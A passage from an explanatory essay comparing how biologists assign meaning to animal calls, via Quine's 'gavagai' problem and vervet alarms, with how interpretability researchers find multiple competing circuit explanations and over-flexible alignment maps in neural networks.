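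A biologist looking for one fitting response to this call would find none. Scarantino and Zanna Clay replied in 2015 that a call can be functionally referential within a particular context even if it isn't in general. Wheeler and Fischer answered that this blurs the boundaries of the concept. Both sides accept that the listener's situation matters, and much of their remaining disagreement is about when to use the term "functionally referential".

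### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a reason to doubt that even complete knowledge of behaviour would settle what a word refers to. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist visits a people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also refer to the rabbit's attached parts or to a brief stage in its life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same". If that word could mean "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who says yes might still be talking about rabbit parts. Quine argued that linguists could compensate for an odd translation of one word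 by changing the translations of others, and so produce incompatible translations that all fit everything the speakers do.

The same applies to the vervets' "eagle" call, which could as well mean "attached eagle parts". A monkey would behave the same way under either reading, so no experiment could distinguish them, and a biologist loses nothing by choosing the simpler label. "Eagle" and "danger from above" are different, because an animal that responds to one will sometimes behave differently from an animal that responds to the other. The cockerels that gave their aerial alarm to a flying raccoon helped researchers separate a similar pair of readings.

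### Several explanations of one small network

Quine's alternatives are contrived, but interpretability researchers have used exhaustive search to find multiple readings that fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for the case where only the first is 1 and the case where only the second is.

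| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single neuron can also fit more than one label. Suppose its activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", but "A and B" if we raise the threshold to 1.5.

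Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to label the neurons in each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the neurons, and checking that both gave the same output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

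The number of circuits may exaggerate the problem. Adding a connection that never changes the answer produces another perfect circuit, so six such connections would turn one circuit into 64. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are stronger evidence of the problem. When the team enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

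These results depend on what Méloux and colleagues counted as an explanation. They treated two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They also tested tiny networks on logic problems. They acknowledge that language models might be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

They also suggest several replies. Stricter tests could require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it would otherwise leave out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one. Researchers could also accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

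Some explanations differ only in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that choosing different variables gives different interpretations. A calculator adds numbers and also switches transistors on and off, and these descriptions are compatible. The two XOR algorithms are closer to competing explanations because they describe the same network at the same level of detail.

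### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

In larger networks, a step in an algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, which converts the activations into new variables. They change one of these variables, convert everything back into activations, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, if there is no limit on the map's complexity, some map passes this test for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task.

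| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | True of text and digital images |
| Every input produces different activations at every layer | Approximately true in practice |
| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order | Likely for large networks and simple algorithms |
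| The network solves the task | False for untrained networks, though the experiments worked on them too |

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated map can identify each input from its distinct activations, look up what the algorithm would output after the proposed change, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The test would succeed even if nothing in the network resembled the algorithm.

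Sutter and colleagues then showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Simple linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task.

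The proof shows that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data. On another task, one of the three proposed algorithms scored only about 50 per cent even with a flexible map, probably because the map was still not flexible enough. On the names task, the map failed on names that were not in its training data, which is good evidence that it had memorised names instead of finding something general about the model.

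Most researchers adopt the obvious remedy of allowing only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained language model storing a step of an algorithm non-linearly, and argues that the choice of permitted maps should depend on the explanation's purpose. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence of more complicated representations. It also shows that linear maps can mislead, for instance by making it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

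*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and stating its alternatives and uncertainty. Such an estimate for the XOR network would list both algorithms.

### Should biologists try to decode animals at all?

Some field scientists think the search for a translation is a mistake. *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, quotes Stephanie King, who co-leads a long-running study of dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia. King thinks it is misleading to present AI as a tool to "crack" or "decode" animal language, and wants researchers to understand dolphin communication on its own terms. Joyce Poole, who studies African elephants, calls the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky". Luke Rendell, who doubted the claim about sperm whale vowels, objects to organisations that treat decoding as a matter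 of "when", not "if".

César Rodríguez-Garavito of New York University is more hopeful, and thinks AI could eventually bring animals' perspectives into laws and policies, such as rules to protect marine life. He also warns that people could use it to lure or manipulate animals. Knowing which calls whales stop answering when ships pass, and at what distance, would help protect them from a noisy shipping lane, and doing so would not require knowing what each call means.

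King's and Poole's criticism applies most strongly to translations into English, which force a call into the closest human word. Neither objects to finding out what calls do, so much of their criticism does not apply if "eagle" is only shorthand for findings about who responds to the call, how and when.

### Claims about use

Researchers can test such findings without deciding what a signal "really" means, provided they name the receiver and the conditions.

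| Label | A claim about use | Receiver and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| "Eagle" | The call makes monkeys look up more often than a leopard alarm does | Vervets on the ground, about 15 metres from the call, with no eagle present |
| "John" | Switching off the neuron makes "John" less likely as the next word | The later layers, on questions about the program or the Gospel |
| "A or B" | Changing these neurons changes the output as the algorithm predicts | The rest of the XOR network, on its four possible inputs |

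Quine's argument does not undermine the claim about vervets, because the reading "attached eagle parts" would lead to the same prediction. The claim can still be wrong, and Ducheminsky's results show that it does not hold for the groups studied in South Africa.

The two XOR algorithms are also compatible when we state them this way. Changing one set of neurons has the effects one algorithm predicts, and changing another set has the effects the other predicts. They conflict only if each is supposed to be the algorithm the network uses.

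But claims about use can be too narrow to be useful. Sutter and colleagues' map correctly predicted what happened when they made changes involving familiar names, even in a network with random weights. It failed when they tried new names, so it was wrong as a claim about how language models keep track of who gave what to whom.
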